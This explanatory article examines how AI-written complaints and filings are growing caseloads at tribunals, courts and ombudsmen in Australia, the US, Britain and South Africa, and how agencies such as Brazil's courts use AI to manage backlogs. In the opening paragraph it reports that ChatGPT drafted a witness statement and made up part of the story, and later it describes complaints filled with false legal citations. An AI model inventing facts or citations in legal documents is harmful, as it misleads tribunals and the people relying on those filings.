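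Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears disputes about dismissal and other workplace matters, received about 30,000 cases a year before 2023. It expected between 50,000 and 55,000 in 2025–26, according to Mondaq's *Rise Of AI “Slop” Fair Work Claims*. The commission's president, Adam Hatcher, thinks AI is the main cause of the increase. He had noticed the same style of writing in many applications. When he tried ChatGPT, it prepared a claim and a witness statement in less than ten minutes and made up part of the story. His conclusion is reasonable, but it isn't based on a count of AI-written claims. The commission has begun researching how applicants use AI, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*.

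US federal courts provide better evidence. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million civil cases. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer had stayed at about 11.3% for years before the release of ChatGPT. It averaged 16.9% afterwards and was still rising in 2025. Total cases per quarter grew by only 2.9%, so the courts' main difficulty was the increase in cases where no lawyer had separated the strong arguments from the weak ones, rather than the overall volume.

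Cohen-Sasson also checked the writing style of a smaller set of complaints for signs of AI, using two categories in which self-representation had risen sharply. Among recent complaints that weren't on standard court forms, 13.9% appeared to be AI-written, after subtracting the share that the test flagged in complaints from before ChatGPT. The flagged complaints cited more law than the others, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. The research doesn't establish that AI caused the rise in self-representation, and the test could miss AI-written text that people had edited heavily.

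In Britain, the growing length of submissions to government may add more reading than their growing number. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, says that Transport for London received 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, only 5% more than its previous record. But complaints to councils, about matters such as missed bin collections, have grown from around two pages to around 20, according to the head of a group that represents council lawyers. A council that went from 1,000 two-page complaints a year to 1,050 complaints of 20 pages each would have 21,000 pages to read instead of 2,000. At two minutes a page, a person would need 700 hours to read them instead of 67. At the price assumed earlier for prospectuses, an AI could read all 21,000 pages for about $21.

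Reading a complaint is only part of the work, because someone still has to find out whether the council really missed the bin collection. It has also become harder to judge a complaint by how well it is written, which was a rough guide when good drafting took effort or a lawyer. Hatcher says the Fair Work Commission can no longer identify hopeless cases as quickly as it could.

The head of South Africa's financial ombud service describes complaints of 150 pages or more that cite laws and cases incorrectly. She told a radio station that she knew of no complaint in which AI had improved the complainant's chances, according to iAfrica's *South Africa's Financial Ombudsman Warns Against AI-Generated Complaints Filled With False Citations*. The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk* reports that the financial firms also use AI to write their replies. Software can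 quickly check whether a cited case exists, but it can't determine from two polished letters which side is telling the truth.

More complaints can still be good for oversight. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, the flagged complaints came disproportionately from people who hadn't appeared in it before, so habitual litigants don't explain the pattern. Some newcomers presumably have real grievances that they would once have given up on. If everyone who received a Robodebt letter had been able to write a competent appeal in ten minutes, the appeals would have overwhelmed the tribunal, but they would also have made it obvious that the errors were widespread.

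### Backlogs where agencies use AI

Brazil's courts have used AI on an unusually large scale. The Brazilian Report (2023) counted at least 66 AI systems in October 2023, when the courts had 82.6 million pending cases. Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025) put the backlog at around 79 million in 2025, although more than 15 million new cases had arrived in the first half of that year. The courts must have been closing cases faster than they received them.

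*AI and Judicial Productivity* describes a system called MIDAS, which groups files with similar text so that court clerks in the city of Fortaleza can prepare many of them at once. This suggests one way AI could have helped.

Brazil is the most encouraging case here, but a fall of about 4% over roughly two years doesn't show how much AI contributed. Courts could have produced the same fall by dropping old cases in bulk. Working in batches also risks errors in individual cases. If 200 customers sue a bank in nearly identical words, a clerk who understands the batch may still miss that one of them never signed the contract. The people who file cases are automating too. Chambers' *The AI Arms Race in the Courts* describes consumer disputes in Brazil in which automated claims receive automated responses.

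AI hasn't kept the workload down at the Fair Work Commission, which by early 2026 was already missing targets such as the one for the share of decisions issued within 12 weeks. According to APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission*, the commission uses AI for tasks such as summarising and transcription, and in October 2026 it disclosed that AI also helps with triage. But the triage is for enterprise agreements, which set pay and conditions for a whole workplace, not for the dismissal claims that have grown so quickly. The commission rules out generative AI for making decisions, so its members' time still limits how many claims it can decide. It disclosed these tools after most of the growth had happened, so this is a weak test of what AI reading could do.

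Mondaq's *Fair Work Commission Releases New AI Guidance* reports that the commission has added procedure: since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses AI to prepare a document has had to say so, explain how they used it, and check the facts and cases in it. Careful checking would save the commission work, but its staff now have one more statement to read in each file, much as Caputo would predict. The Australian government is instead trying to reduce procedure. Mondaq's *New Legislation To Address AI And The Fair Work Commission's Caseload Challenge* describes a bill that would remove some preliminary hearings and let the commission stop people from repeatedly filing hopeless claims.

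Agencies can also limit what people send them. Some British organisations are considering word limits and fixed templates, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’*. A template with fields for what happened, when, and what the person wants would help a human reader as much as an AI. But it could exclude complaints that don't fit those fields, such as a complaint about the rule itself.

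The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service plans to combine several of these methods. It expects 228,600 new complaints this year, 15% more than it budgeted for, and blames AI for part of the increase, according to LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*. For 2027–28 it has budgeted for 273,100 new complaints and aims to resolve 290,000. It expects AI to help, along with wider powers to dismiss unsuitable cases and a new registration stage that will screen complaints before a caseworker sees them.

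If the plan works, the service's backlog will shrink by about 17,000 cases. The service could achieve this by understanding complaints faster or by turning more of them away. It could inexpensively check whether it understands complaints by sending complainants a one-paragraph AI summary of their case and asking whether it is right. Complainants know what they meant to complain about, so they can judge the summary, but the check would be less reliable for those who let a chatbot decide what their complaint was.
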